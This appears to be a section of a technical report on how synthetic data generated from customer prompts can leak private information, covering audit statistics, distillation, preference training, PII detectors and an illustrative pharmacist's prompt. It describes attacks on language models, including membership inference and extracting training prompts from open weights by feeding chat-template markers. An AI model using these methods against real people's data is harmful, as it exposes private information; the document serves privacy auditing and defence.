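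Their canaries are also easier to make. They described the kind of email they wanted to an off-the-shelf model and sampled at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more common. This requires no private data, so testers can read the canaries and plant as many copies as they like without exposing a real customer. The method needs only one synthetic dataset and no reference models, although testers still have to train the second model.

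Canaries can contaminate the synthetic data the firm wants. With ten copies of each, they made up 6.4% of the training emails, and the synthetic emails became less like real ones. A firm that plants canaries in its production run should use fewer copies, or audit a separate generator trained the same way.

### Comparing seed prompts with held-out prompts

*Phantoms and Disclosures* (Amin, Das and colleagues, 2026) develops an audit that uses held-out real records as a control group. The tester flips a coin for each user to decide whether the generator receives their data. Users whose data it receives are here called seed users, and the rest form the held-out set. A firm that has already set aside data for validation can use that as the held-out set, provided the split was random.

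The tester then lists rare features in the original data and looks for them in the synthetic data. In the main tests, a piece of PII or a string of words counts as rare if it belongs to exactly one user. Amin and colleagues used three types of feature:

- **PII:** strings such as names, phone numbers and account numbers, which they found with a Google detection tool.
- **Exact wording:** sequences of 11 to 20 consecutive words.
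- **Meaning:** an embedding of the whole record, which is a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. A record counts as rare if it is among the 5% that are least similar to their ten nearest neighbours.

The mention of the clinic manager's mould inspection isn't PII and is far shorter than 11 words. The comparison of meaning might catch it, but only if her whole request is unusual enough to count as rare. Testers can define new features with this method, so a support firm could add short phrases that only one customer has used.

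If a seed user's rare feature appears in the synthetic data, the generator may have copied it. The generator can't have copied a held-out user's rare feature from that user's record, which it never received, so a match with a held-out user is called a phantom disclosure. Amin and colleagues suggest three causes. The generator may have learned a general pattern from the seeds, such as a common area code, and completed it with digits that happen to be right. It may have learned the format of phone numbers before it received any seeds. Or the model it is based on may have been trained on public web pages that contain the held-out person's data.

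If the two groups are the same size, all three causes should produce about as many matches among seed users as among held-out users. An excess among seed users is therefore evidence of leakage, even if the tester doesn't know which cause applies. The coin-flip test serves the same purpose as the European regulators' test with and without one person's records. It covers many people in a single run, but its result applies to the group rather than to each person.

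### The test statistic and the bound on ε

Let dᵢ be the number of user i's rare features that appear in the synthetic data. The test statistic T is the sum of dᵢ over the seed users. If the generator learned nothing from its input, the coin flips alone decide which matches belong to seed users, and T should be about half the total. With equal chances of being a seed or a held-out user, Amin and colleagues conclude that the generator did learn from individual records if

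$$T\;\ge\;\frac12\sum_i d_i+\sqrt{\frac12\ln\!\left(\frac1\alpha\right)\sum_i d_i^2}\,.$$

Here α is the highest acceptable probability of a false alarm, set at 5%. The square root allows for chance. It uses the squares of dᵢ because all of one user's matches fall on the same side of the split, so ten matches from one user are weaker evidence than ten matches from ten users.

Subtracting the same allowance from T and dividing by the total number of matches gives a lower bound on the share of matches that goes to seed users:

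$$\hat p=\frac{T-\sqrt{\frac12\ln(1/\alpha)\sum_i d_i^2}}{\sum_i d_i}\,.$$

If this bound is above 0.5, the test has found leakage. It also limits how strong a DP guarantee the generator could have. With an even split, a generator that satisfies DP with a given ε can send an expected share of at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the matches to seed users. Turning this round gives

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\ln\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}\,.$$

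This is only a lower bound on ε. It holds with 95% confidence, and the δ that firms normally use makes almost no difference to it. A result of 0.4 rules out any claim that ε is 0.3, but the true value could be 10, or the process might have no differential privacy guarantee at all.

### A worked example

The Finance dataset contains 55,940 invented financial documents full of invented PII. Amin and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model without privacy protection on about half of them, then generated 100,000 synthetic documents. The synthetic documents contained 763 pieces of rare PII from the original data; 492 belonged to seed records and 271 to held-out records.

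If each match came from a different record, the sum of the squares is also 763, and the allowance for luck is √(½ × ln 20 × 763), or about 33.8. Adding this to half of 763 gives a threshold of 415.3. The observed 492 is well above the threshold, which shows leakage. The lower bound on the seed share is (492 − 33.8)/763, or about 0.60, which makes ε at least 0.41. Amin and colleagues report slightly lower figures, 0.590 and 0.364, presumably because some records had more than one match.

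Of the 763 matches, 492 belong to seed records and 271 to held-out records. Amin and colleagues point out that phantoms, or coincidental matches, make up more than 35% of the total, since the held-out matches are all phantoms. The true proportion is probably about twice that, because seed records should have roughly as many coincidental matches as held-out records. On that estimate, only about 221 of the 492 seed matches are real disclosures.

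They then fine-tuned the same model using DP-SGD (ε = 10), which limits each example's influence on training and adds noise. This time the 100,000 synthetic documents contained 26 matches, 15 from seed records and 11 from held-out records. If each match came from a different record, the allowance is 6.2 and the threshold is 19.2, so 15 isn't enough to show leakage. A fair coin tossed 26 times comes up heads 15 or more times about 28% of the time. The lower bound is about 0.34, and the published figure is 0.302.

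The seed records' share of the matches was similar in both cases, at 64% without DP and 58% with it. The DP data passed partly because it had only 26 matches, too few to show a moderate imbalance. Even a 64% share, or about 17 matches, would have passed. The number of seed matches improved more clearly, falling from 492 to 15. Held-out matches also fell, from 271 to 11. Stopping the generator from copying seed records wouldn't by itself explain the fall in held-out matches, so the DP model had probably also learned less about what PII in these documents looks like.

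### Results for rewriting, fine-tuning and DP-SGD

Amin and colleagues also tested having Google's Gemini 3 Flash rewrite one seed record at a time, with instructions to leave out PII and avoid copying exact sentences. The table shows the PII matches for all three methods. Panorama contains online posts by invented people, Panorama+ contains structured profiles of those people, and Postings contains real job advertisements from LinkedIn.

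| Method | Dataset | Seed matches | Held-out matches | Lower bound on seed share | Leakage shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting | Finance | 17 | 14 | 0.315 | No |
| Rewriting | Panorama | 37 | 2 | 0.743 | Yes |
| Rewriting | Panorama+ | 1 | 1 | 0.000 | No |
| Rewriting | Postings | 116 | 5 | 0.836 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Finance | 492 | 271 | 0.590 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Panorama | 39 | 16 | 0.544 | Yes |
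| Fine-tuning | Panorama+ | 356 | 230 | 0.556 | Yes |
| DP-SGD | Finance | 15 | 11 | 0.302 | No |
| DP-SGD | Panorama | 1 | 2 | 0.000 | No |
| DP-SGD | Panorama+ | 0 | 0 | 0.000 | No |

The instruction to leave out PII clearly didn't always work, and neither did the instruction not to copy sentences. The rewritten Finance data contained 28,278 rare sequences of 11 to 20 words from the original documents, of which 26,602 came from seed records.

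On comments from the *New York Times* website, the test did not find leakage, even though 1,358 of the 1,368 matching sequences came from seed records. A tester who looked only at the verdict would have missed some obvious copying. The sequences overlap, so one copied passage of 20 words produces 55 matches. The published bound implies that the 1,368 matches provide about as much evidence as three separate records.

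Amin and colleagues also used the matches to guess whether each record was a seed. For rewriting, comparing meanings worked best. Among the rare records, it reached an AUC of 0.93 on the *New York Times* comments, 0.86 on tweets and 0.75 on the job advertisements, but only 0.65 on Panorama+, 0.53 on Finance and 0.52 on Panorama. The canary method counts word pairs, which rewriting changes, and it scored between 0.51 and 0.53 on all six datasets.

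These guesses also gave lower bounds on ε. Comparing meanings gave bounds of 5.28 for the *New York Times* comments, 5.01 for the tweets and 2.73 for the job advertisements. A bound of 5.28 means that, after allowing for luck, at least 99.5% of the records the attacker identified as seeds were seeds. The canary method's highest bound was 1.77, on Finance.

A firm can expect high scores when it rewrites one record at a time, because every seed record has a rewrite in the dataset that is meant to keep its meaning, and held-out records have none. The harm from a match depends on what the rewrite kept. In one example, the original commenter argued that football's governing body would never strip titles from three Colombian clubs funded by drug cartels. The closest synthetic comment contained the same club names and the same argument in new words. The original comment was already public, but a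 rewrite that kept as much of the clinic manager's request would include her mould inspection.

On the fine-tuned data, guesses about individual records were much weaker. Matching exact wording gave an AUC of 0.63 on Finance and 0.53 on Panorama, and did no better than chance on Panorama+. Even so, individual guesses based on PII gave lower bounds on ε of 0.65 for Finance and 1.13 for Panorama.

For the DP-SGD data, every lower bound on ε was zero, and none of the comparisons between seed and held-out records showed leakage. On Finance, the synthetic documents contained 13,693 rare word sequences from the originals, but 6,424 of these appeared in held-out records. Financial documents contain a lot of standard wording, which may explain many of the held-out matches.

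The canary method found one significant signal in the DP data, with an AUC of 0.56 on Panorama+. With 500 planted canaries and 500 held back, chance would rarely produce a score that high. The same DP data contained no rare PII or rare word sequences, so a tester who only looked for disclosures would have found nothing. Panorama+ is the smallest of the datasets, with 9,674 profiles, so the canaries made up a larger part of its training data. The result is consistent with the DP guarantee, because ε = 10 would in theory allow an attacker to be right far more often than this.

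### What a passed audit cannot prove

An audit can show that a dataset leaks, but if it finds nothing, the dataset may be safe or the test may have been too weak. Mitchell and colleagues call low measured leakage a "necessary but often insufficient" condition for privacy. They trained a model with so little noise that its DP guarantee was practically meaningless, then attacked the model directly. The leakage they measured stayed below their threshold for concern with every older type of canary they tried and exceeded it only with their new canaries, so a tester in 2025 could have approved that setting in good faith.

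Audits of private methods often find much less leakage than their privacy guarantees allow. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) reports that practical attacks on a method called private evolution fell well short of the theoretical limit. The gap narrowed when the tests used highly random artificial datasets, so at least part of it probably came from weak tests. A tight audit also needed several runs, which makes it expensive for a firm to repeat on every dataset.

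Some popular checks are too weak to be much use. For example, a firm might measure the distance between each synthetic record and the closest real one, then approve the dataset if none are too close. *The DCR Delusion* (2025) found that this check consistently missed leaks, including values that uniquely identified a person. One revealing value barely affects the distance if everything else in the record is different. A synthetic request that mentions the mould inspection could therefore pass if the rest of it looks nothing like the clinic manager's request.

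Averages can hide people who are at higher risk. In one test without DP, Sun and colleagues attacked unusual and randomly chosen legal documents under the same conditions. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they identified 50% of the unusual documents that the generator had received, but only 12% of the random ones. The overall AUCs for the two groups did not differ significantly.

Sun and colleagues also report that under DP, a tenth of the records accounted for about 40% of the remaining leakage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each estimate covers only 19 to 36 records, and with purely random scores the top tenth of 30 records would account for about 42% of the positive total. Most of their DP results also have AUCs near 0.6, which choosing the best of 32 measures in hindsight could produce without any leakage. The evidence that unusual records are more exposed is therefore stronger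 for ordinary fine-tuning than for DP.

A held-out comparison can miss a company's leaked secret if the tester splits the data wrongly. The standard test covers only rare features, so it misses the furniture maker's factory closure, which isn't rare in the company's prompts. The tester could look for features shared by more users, but if random assignment splits the company's employees between the two groups, the closure will appear in both. To avoid this, the tester would have to hold out entire companies, which is impossible if all the prompts come from one company. Amin and colleagues also found that the test lost power when they looked for features shared by more users, because fewer such features appeared in the synthetic data.

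A passing result applies only to the dataset tested. Meeus and colleagues found that the word-pair attack became stronger when the attacker had more synthetic text from the same generator. A firm that audits 10,000 instructions and later releases a million should therefore test the larger set.

### When a phantom disclosure does harm

Phantoms can expose a person even though they don't come from that person's own prompt, because readers of the dataset can't tell a phantom from a copy. Suppose Maren Holt's prompt is in the held-out set, and the generator still happens to write an instruction that matches her circumstances. Her colleagues would recognise her, and what they read about her would be true.

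A phantom can also harm someone if it is false. The generator might attach a real customer's name to an invented debt, or put someone's phone number in an advertisement for a product they don't sell. If the base model was trained on web pages about a person, the synthetic data may also spread true information about them that the firm never collected. Amin and colleagues accept that data that only appears to leak private information can still cause problems in practice.

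A firm therefore needs both counts. The excess among seed users measures how much leakage the firm added by using their prompts, and the total measures how much real people's information readers will find. DP limits the excess but doesn't prevent coincidences. The 26 PII matches in the DP version of Finance would be a problem if they were real account numbers, whichever group they came from.

Searching the synthetic data for every real customer's details and deleting the matches would break the DP guarantee, because the search uses the private records again. The firm can instead replace every name, phone number and account number in the synthetic text with a fictional one, without checking whether it belongs to a customer. That would deal with phone numbers, but not with an invented pharmacist who resembles Holt.

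## What the customised model can reveal

Many more people may use a customised model than see the synthetic instructions used to train it. If a firm trains the model only on those instructions and public text, the model can't reveal more about the seed prompts than the instructions do. Several common training practices remove this limit, and a firm can easily adopt one without noticing.

### Why the dataset limits the model

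An attacker who holds the synthetic dataset can learn anything about the seeds that an attacker could learn from the customised model. Suppose Maren Holt's manager finds a method of questioning the model that shows whether her prompt was among the seeds. Anyone with the dataset could run the same training program on it, starting from the same public base model, and question the resulting copy in the same way. The copy would differ from the original only by chance, so the method would work equally often on both.

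Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. If S stands for the seeds, D for the synthetic dataset and M for the customised model, then

$$I(S;M)\;\le\;I(S;D),$$

where I(S;M) is the mutual information, or the average number of bits that the model conveys about the seeds. The post-processing rule of differential privacy rests on the same reasoning. Both require that, once the firm has fixed D, nothing else in the training depends on the seeds.

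The inequality compares the best possible attacks, but a tester has only the known ones, so a test of the model can find a leak that a search of the dataset missed. Mitchell and colleagues found leaks this way with the second model they trained on synthetic emails. A firm that has already trained a customised model on its synthetic data can use that model to audit the dataset.

The limit applies only to information, so the model could still do more harm than the dataset. Five annotators may see the dataset while thousands of people use the model. A colleague of Holt's who would never search a million instructions might well ask the model one question about night shifts.

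Reading the synthetic text is also a poor way to judge how much it can pass on. In research on subliminal learning, a model instructed to be obsessed with cats writes only sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers sometimes comes to like cats too. Earlier work suggested that this might happen only if both models start from the same weights, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that they need not share starting weights, architecture or pretraining text. This is consistent with the limit, since the numbers must carry the preference in some form. The research is a reason to distrust inspection by eye, but a liking for cats is very different from an account number, so it isn't evidence that customer details can be passed on this way.

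### Training practices that remove the limit

The most serious exception arises when the customised model starts from the generator. A firm that has fine-tuned a generator on real prompts may want to keep training it on the filtered samples, because it has already been trained on material from the field. The filters act only on the samples, so anything the generator memorised is still in its weights when this training begins. Meeus and colleagues found that attacking a generator directly works much better than attacking its synthetic text. An attacker with access to the customised model may do nearly as well as one with access to the generator itself, although the later training probably overwrites some of what the generator learned.

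If the firm trained the generator with differential privacy, this exception doesn't apply. The generator's weights are then differentially private, as its samples are, and the guarantee covers any model that starts from those weights. It doesn't cover a model that starts from last year's customised model if the firm trained that one on real logs.

Some firms will mix real prompts with the synthetic ones so that the model stays used to the way customers write. The synthetic data does not protect those prompts, or any real agents' replies that the firm uses as training answers. Ratings can also bring real conversations into the training data, as when a customer gives a reply a thumbs down and the firm trains on the rated conversation.

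A much smaller leak occurs when a firm saves ten versions of the model during training and keeps the one that does best on customers' real prompts. That choice can reveal at most log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits of information about all the prompts together, so it is unlikely to expose anyone. Without added noise, though, it would still break a differential privacy guarantee.

### Leakage through a teacher model

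A firm might try to keep real answers away from the model it is training by showing them only to another model. In a method called on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer to a prompt. A teacher model, which is also given the real answer, calculates how probable each possible next word should be at every point in the student's text, and the student learns to match those probabilities. The real answer is never part of the student's input or the text it learns to write.

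In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether this hides the records. They trained 15 student models on maths, medical questions and programming, then tried to tell 512 records used in training from 512 that were not. The usual test, which checks whether the model gives the real answer an unusually high probability, was close to guessing, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.56. Their own attack has the student write eight new answers, then looks for words to which the student gives a higher probability than any of eight comparison models trained without the record. It reached an average AUC of 0.875. A version for attackers who can see the text but not the probabilities still scored between 0.66 and 0.85.

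The attacker in this experiment already has the full record, knows how the firm trained the student and can train eight models for comparison. An auditor inside the firm could meet these conditions, but few outsiders could. The prompts were real and the student trained on them directly, so the scores don't show how much of the leak came from the answers. The result is still a warning for anyone who runs only the usual test, because all 15 models would have passed it.

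A student model can also leak information about records that only its teacher trained on. In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on half of a public instruction set and students only on the other half. They then attacked the students to find out what the teachers had trained on. With one of the stronger attacks, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.83 across six training methods. Averaged over all seven attacks, it was only about 0.6 for students based on GPT-2, so the amount an attacker can learn depends heavily on their skill.

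One of the six methods trains the student on text that the teacher writes, which is similar to training a customised model on a generator's output. This method was among the leakier ones, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the teacher's text probably contains sentences from its private data. These results are consistent with the data processing inequality, because the students could learn only what the teachers' outputs contained.

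*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) had already reported the same kind of leak. Its attacks were strongest when the student's training data resembled the teacher's. A firm customising a model creates this resemblance on purpose, because it wants synthetic instructions that are similar to its customers' prompts.

Training a model on text written by a teacher model, instead of on the original data, reduces word-for-word copying. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a large teacher model on a million extracts from web pages, then had it complete each one from its first 50 tokens. They trained a smaller student model on the resulting text and another model of the same size on the original extracts. Given the first 50 tokens of an extract, the model trained on the originals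 reproduced the next 50 exactly in 0.17% of cases, and the student did so in 0.07%.

Most of what the student copied was text that the other models had also memorised. It had also memorised 50 extracts that the teacher had memorised but the directly trained model had not. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the real extracts memorised only 18 of these. These numbers are tiny out of a million extracts, but the test counts only exact copies of 50 tokens, so it would not detect a student that mentioned the clinic's mould inspection in its own words.

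### An experiment on models tuned with generated text

*Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security Symposium 2025) argues that tuning a model on generated text can make privacy worse. The paper reports two experiments with Pythia, a family of open models whose pretraining data is public.

In the email experiment, the researchers had the largest Pythia model continue the openings of 2,220 messages from the Enron archive, then fine-tuned three smaller Pythia models on the results. They tested each model by showing it five names with their email addresses, followed by a sixth name, and counted a match if its answer was at least 80% similar to the correct address. They ran this test on 1,000 rows of the archive, using four ways of laying out the names. With the most successful layout, matches rose after fine-tuning from 36 to 52 for the 410-million-parameter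 model, from 41 to 53 for the 1.4-billion model, and from 48 to 58 for the 2.8-billion model.

The other experiment followed the Self-Instruct procedure. Akkus and colleagues wrote 64 legal tasks with 75 worked examples, and Meta's Llama 3 generated up to 4,000 more. They fine-tuned a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on these, then tested whether an attacker could tell which court opinions were in the model's pretraining data. An attack based on the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts a text, had an AUC of 0.505 before tuning and 0.849 afterwards. The AUCs of three other attacks rose from 0.47–0.53 to 0.73–0.87.

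The second experiment doesn't measure whether a customer's seed prompt would leak, because the court opinions used as members came from Pythia's pretraining data, not from the seeds. The email experiment is harder to interpret because a correct address could have come from either pretraining or the later training text. The emails were in Pythia's pretraining data, but the 1,000 rows tested were also among the 2,220 whose openings went to the generator, and the researchers' diagram of the procedure shows those real openings kept in the training text.

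A matching address could also have been a guess. Akkus and colleagues repeated the test after replacing the real names and addresses with invented ones, and also used OPT, a Meta model with no email in its pretraining data. For most layouts, the number of matches stayed level or rose, in some cases by about 40%. They take this as confirmation of the risk, but neither model can have remembered the invented addresses from pretraining, so tuning on emails probably taught the models how people form an address from a name, such as an initial followed by a surname. These matches resemble phantom disclosures. Counting matches for people whose emails played no part in the generation would have shown how many to expect from guessing alone.

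The increases are also small. An extra 10 to 16 matches among 1,000 rows could be partly due to chance, and Akkus and colleagues searched for the learning rate that produced the most matches before reporting them.

Chance can't so easily explain the results for court opinions, which reflect a real change between the tests. The attack used 100 opinions from the pretraining data and 100 others, and with samples of that size an AUC would rarely differ from its true value by more than 0.08. The published scores are the best from up to 96 combinations of settings, but the best of 96 sets of random guesses would usually score only about 0.6.

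It is less clear that tuning changed what the model remembered. The researchers gave the untuned model the plain text of each opinion but put the same text inside an instruction template for the tuned model. They reason, fairly, that an attacker may choose whichever format works best, but they report no score for the untuned model with the template or the tuned model without it. The real documents in the seed tasks also came from the same split of the data as the 100 non-members, so the two groups may differ in more than membership, although this would more likely make non-members look familiar and lower the score. The highest-risk model had trained on only 250 generated examples, which seems very few to expose so much of a model's pretraining.

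The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, namely that tuning on generated text from a field may make a model better at supplying personal details from that field, whether it remembers or guesses them. The data processing inequality does not protect against this, because it limits only what the model reveals about the seeds. A firm whose base model was already trained on real customer logs has more reason to worry than one that starts from a public model.

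### Recovering training data from a released model

A firm that releases a customised model's weights may also reveal much of the model's training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen. During alignment training, chat models learn that special markers separate the user's turns from the model's. When given only the marker that opens the user's turn, the model writes a user's prompt and then answers it. Many of these prompts closely resemble ones from its training.

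Barbero and colleagues generated a million samples from OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its training data, and searched its 939,000 fine-tuning examples for the closest match to each sample. They found almost no memorisation when they compared spelling, but at least ten times as much when they compared meaning. In one case, the model reproduced an arithmetic question, its answer and its garbled working, but changed most of the multiple-choice options. The two versions scored 0.99 for similarity in meaning but 0.70 for similarity in spelling, which is below the usual threshold for a copy.

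Some matches may be coincidences, since a standard maths problem will closely resemble one of the 939,000 examples whether or not the model memorised it. Even so, a smaller OLMo model trained on about 930,000 extracted samples did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, though it was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

Against a customised model, this attack would recover synthetic instructions, because the model trained on those. An outsider could then search them for traces of the customer prompts that seeded them, as if the firm had published part of the dataset. A firm that plans to release the weights should therefore test its synthetic data as strictly as if it were publishing the data. If the firm mixed real prompts into the training data, the attack might recover some of those directly.

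The attack is harder on a model that people can reach only through a chat window, because the provider's software adds the markers. Barbero and colleagues tested only open models and leave open whether a user could imitate the markers well enough for the attack to work on a closed one.

Barbero and colleagues also found training questions in the output of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. This training rewards good answers and never directly teaches the model to write the question. But many of the questions became more probable after training, some rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, and the model repeated some word for word. The researchers don't know why. A firm that leaves prompts out of the training loss therefore can't be sure that the model won't repeat them.

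### Memorisation in preference training

Developers can train the final model directly on the preferred and rejected answers instead of training a reward model on ratings. In *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024) compared these two methods and ordinary fine-tuning. They used a few thousand machine-written Python examples, some containing invented file paths with people's names. They counted an example as memorised if the model nearly reproduced its ending and a control model that hadn't trained on it did not.

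| How the model used the examples | Model | Examples memorised | Private file paths repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Gemini Nano-1 | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Gemini Nano-1 | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference training | Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

A reward model gives only a score for each answer, so little of the text it trained on can reach the final model. But the reward model itself trained on the examples, so a firm that releases it can't rely on the 0.9% figure. A model given direct preference training memorised about as many whole examples as one given ordinary fine-tuning, but hardly any file paths. The 50% figure for ordinary fine-tuning probably overstates the risk to a real secret, because each path appeared in about 15 examples.

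*Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024) also argues that a popular form of direct preference training overfits to the ratings data more than reinforcement learning with a reward model. A support firm that wants to learn from customers' ratings of real conversations would therefore do better to train a reward model on those ratings, though this would still use real conversations.

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove what a model memorised earlier. Of 319 examples that Pappu and colleagues' model had memorised in fine-tuning, between 43% and 47% remained memorised after reinforcement learning. How much remains depends partly on a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The model still repeated private file paths in 54.8% of its completions with a strong penalty, and in 12.6% with a weak one. Fewer than 0.5% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning itself were memorised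 after 70 passes, but the test counted only near-exact continuations, and Barbero and colleagues' results suggest that such tests miss much of what a model memorises.

### Other choices that change the risk

Many firms fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They usually choose it to save money, but it also reduces memorisation. *Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) reports up to ten times less memorisation than with full fine-tuning, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) also reports much less memorisation in GPT-2 and Llama 3 models.

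Hiding whether a prompt was used in training is harder than hiding its wording. In Lu and colleagues' tests on one student model, LoRA lowered the attack's AUC from 0.85–0.97 to 0.65–0.79, which is still a clear signal. Their attack did no better than guessing only when they added clipping and noise, for a DP guarantee of about ε = 8. The generator that Meeus and colleagues successfully attacked was also trained with LoRA, though it was trained on each canary 12 times.

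A lower learning rate also reduces leakage, and Akkus and colleagues recommend it. In their legal experiment, however, the models trained at the two lowest rates answered legal questions about as badly as the untuned model, so they may have leaked less because they had learned less. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, smaller student models leaked less but also lost some quality.

Repetition raises the risk, and synthetic data can add repetition that wasn't in the logs. Holt may have written one prompt, but if the generator turns it into ten similar instructions, the customised model trains on her circumstances ten times. A firm that knows which seed produced each instruction can limit how many it keeps per seed. Otherwise, it can at least remove instructions that mean nearly the same thing.

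Borkar and colleagues found that they could predict which extracts a student would memorise, mainly from how well each one compresses. When they removed the 706 extracts that one student had memorised and trained a new student, the new one memorised only four. Filtering out such extracts could be a simple safeguard, but it would probably leave an unusual prompt like Holt's in the training data, because text that compresses well tends to be repetitive, such as standard notices.

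If real prompts, answers or ratings have entered training by any route, a clean audit of the synthetic dataset doesn't cover the finished model. The firm then has to repeat the comparison between seed and held-out prompts on the model itself. It should check the probability the model gives to the original text, and also compare the answers the model writes with that text, by meaning as well as wording.

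## Removing identifiers and rewriting prompts

Firms usually try to prevent leaks by masking PII in the seed prompts or replacing it with invented values, then having a model paraphrase the result. They may also drop synthetic instructions that closely match a seed, and keep only topics that enough customers raise. These steps remove a lot of sensitive text, but none of them puts a limit on what a reader can learn about one person.

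### One prompt, step by step

Maren Holt's message to the rota company, with a staff number added for illustration, might change like this:

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I'm Maren Holt, staff number 40718, the only night pharmacist at our island hospital. How do I block out Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings for dialysis without my manager seeing the reason? |
| Masking | I'm NAME, staff number NUMBER, the only night pharmacist at our island hospital. How do I block out Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings for dialysis without my manager seeing the reason? |
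| Invented values | I'm Clara Voss, staff number 58213, the only night pharmacist at our island hospital. How do I block out Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday mornings for dialysis without my manager seeing the reason? |
| Paraphrase | I cover every night shift in the pharmacy of a small island hospital. Can I mark three mornings a week as unavailable for dialysis while keeping the cause hidden from my supervisor? |

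Masking removes the two strings a stranger could look up, and the paraphrase also drops the weekdays. Both versions keep the night shifts, the pharmacy, the island and the dialysis, so Holt's colleagues would still recognise her.

The last two steps wouldn't help her either. The original and the paraphrase share only nine words in the same order, which gives a ROUGE-L score of about 0.28. That is far below the 0.7 cutoff in *Self-Instruct*, so the filter would keep the paraphrase. A minimum count would also keep the topic, because many people want to hide the reason for an absence.

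Stricter instructions to the paraphrasing model could protect her. If the model changed the job, the workplace and the illness, the new prompt might be from a shift worker asking how to keep weekly appointments private, which many people could have written. But the model would have to identify the details in each prompt that single out its writer, and the firm couldn't be sure that it had.

### What PII detectors miss

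Yu and colleagues checked how much PII was left in a public dataset of 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Its publishers said they had done their best to remove every conversation that contained PII. After dropping duplicates and very short instructions, Yu and colleagues had 12,472 instructions left. They asked GPT-3.5 to flag full names, unique identifiers such as email addresses, places, organisations, job titles and specific times. It flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text, and over a fifth of the instructions contained at least one.

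Many of the pieces GPT-3.5 flagged were harmless, such as the names of characters in *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers read 150 flagged pieces of each type and judged that between 20.7% (for names) and 41.3% (for job titles) were sensitive. Even the lowest rate implies more than 1,200 sensitive pieces in the dataset, which fits their estimate of at least a thousand. The true number could be higher, since they didn't look for anything GPT-3.5 had missed. But a job title alone rarely identifies anyone, so the researchers did not find a thousand identifiable people.

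In a 2023 test that Yu and colleagues cite, GPT-4 missed some personal information in over 20% of the documents in a standard benchmark. Detectors have improved since then. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a small open model that masks eight types of PII. The table shows its recall, the share of PII it found.

| Test | Recall |
|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, PII-Masking-300k | 98% |
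| Legal and medical questions, before fine-tuning | 79.5% |
| Legal and medical questions, after training on a tenth of the available examples | 96% |
| Short texts with a clue before the PII, such as "my home number is" | 86% |
| Short texts with the clue after the PII | 71% |
| PII with no clue | 58% |

A detector that finds 98% of PII would still leave 2,000 pieces in a firm's logs if they contained 100,000. Detection can also be much worse than the average. In the short texts, Privacy Filter found only 41% of private addresses when the clue came first, and 21% when there was no clue. Customers often answer a support agent's question with just a number or an address, so a firm should give the detector the whole conversation.

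An independent test gave much lower scores. In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 machine-written records in 25 languages, containing 51 types of personal information. They scored each detector by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged items that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best with 0.636, followed by GPT-4.1 with 0.597. Privacy Filter scored 0.512 and Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool, scored 0.195. For the most sensitive information, such as health, religion and criminal offences, recall ranged from 7% for Presidio to 77% for Claude.

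The test puts Privacy Filter at a disadvantage, because the tool has only eight categories and was never meant to find all 51 types. Newer language models may also do better than the two tested. Still, a firm that relies on Presidio alone will probably miss most of the information its customers would least want published.

Benchmarks also differ in what they count as PII. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, relabelled a popular benchmark using detailed definitions. In five categories, including passport and credit card numbers, between 59% and 86% of the positive examples counted only under the original labels. One was a code labelled as a passport number in a sentence that didn't mention a passport. A firm therefore can't learn much about its own logs from a high score on a public benchmark, and would learn more by labelling a few hundred of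 its own prompts.

Hsu and Berlin also built a detector small enough to scan all of a company's traffic. It covers 12 types of structured identifier, such as phone and bank account numbers, but not names, so it might catch some of the most dangerous strings in a support log and still miss "Maren Holt".

A firm can lower the detection threshold to catch more identifiers, but it will then mask more harmless text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found that generic tools mistake mathematical notation for identifiers. Language models given the mathematical context made up to 90% fewer false detections while finding about as much real PII. Error codes and part numbers probably cause similar false detections in technical support. Human checkers could correct both missed identifiers and false detections, but they would have to read the prompts that the firm is trying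 to keep from annotators.

### Replacing PII with invented values

Replacing identifiers with invented values keeps the prompt natural, so the customised model doesn't learn to write placeholders such as NAME. It also makes the detector's misses harder to spot, because a reader can't easily tell a real name from the invented ones around it.

*SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a trial in which a Claude model tried to recover the original values from 100 messages and recovered none. The result is encouraging but not surprising, since an invented phone number contains no information about the real one. The trial didn't test whether someone could identify the writer from the rest of the message.

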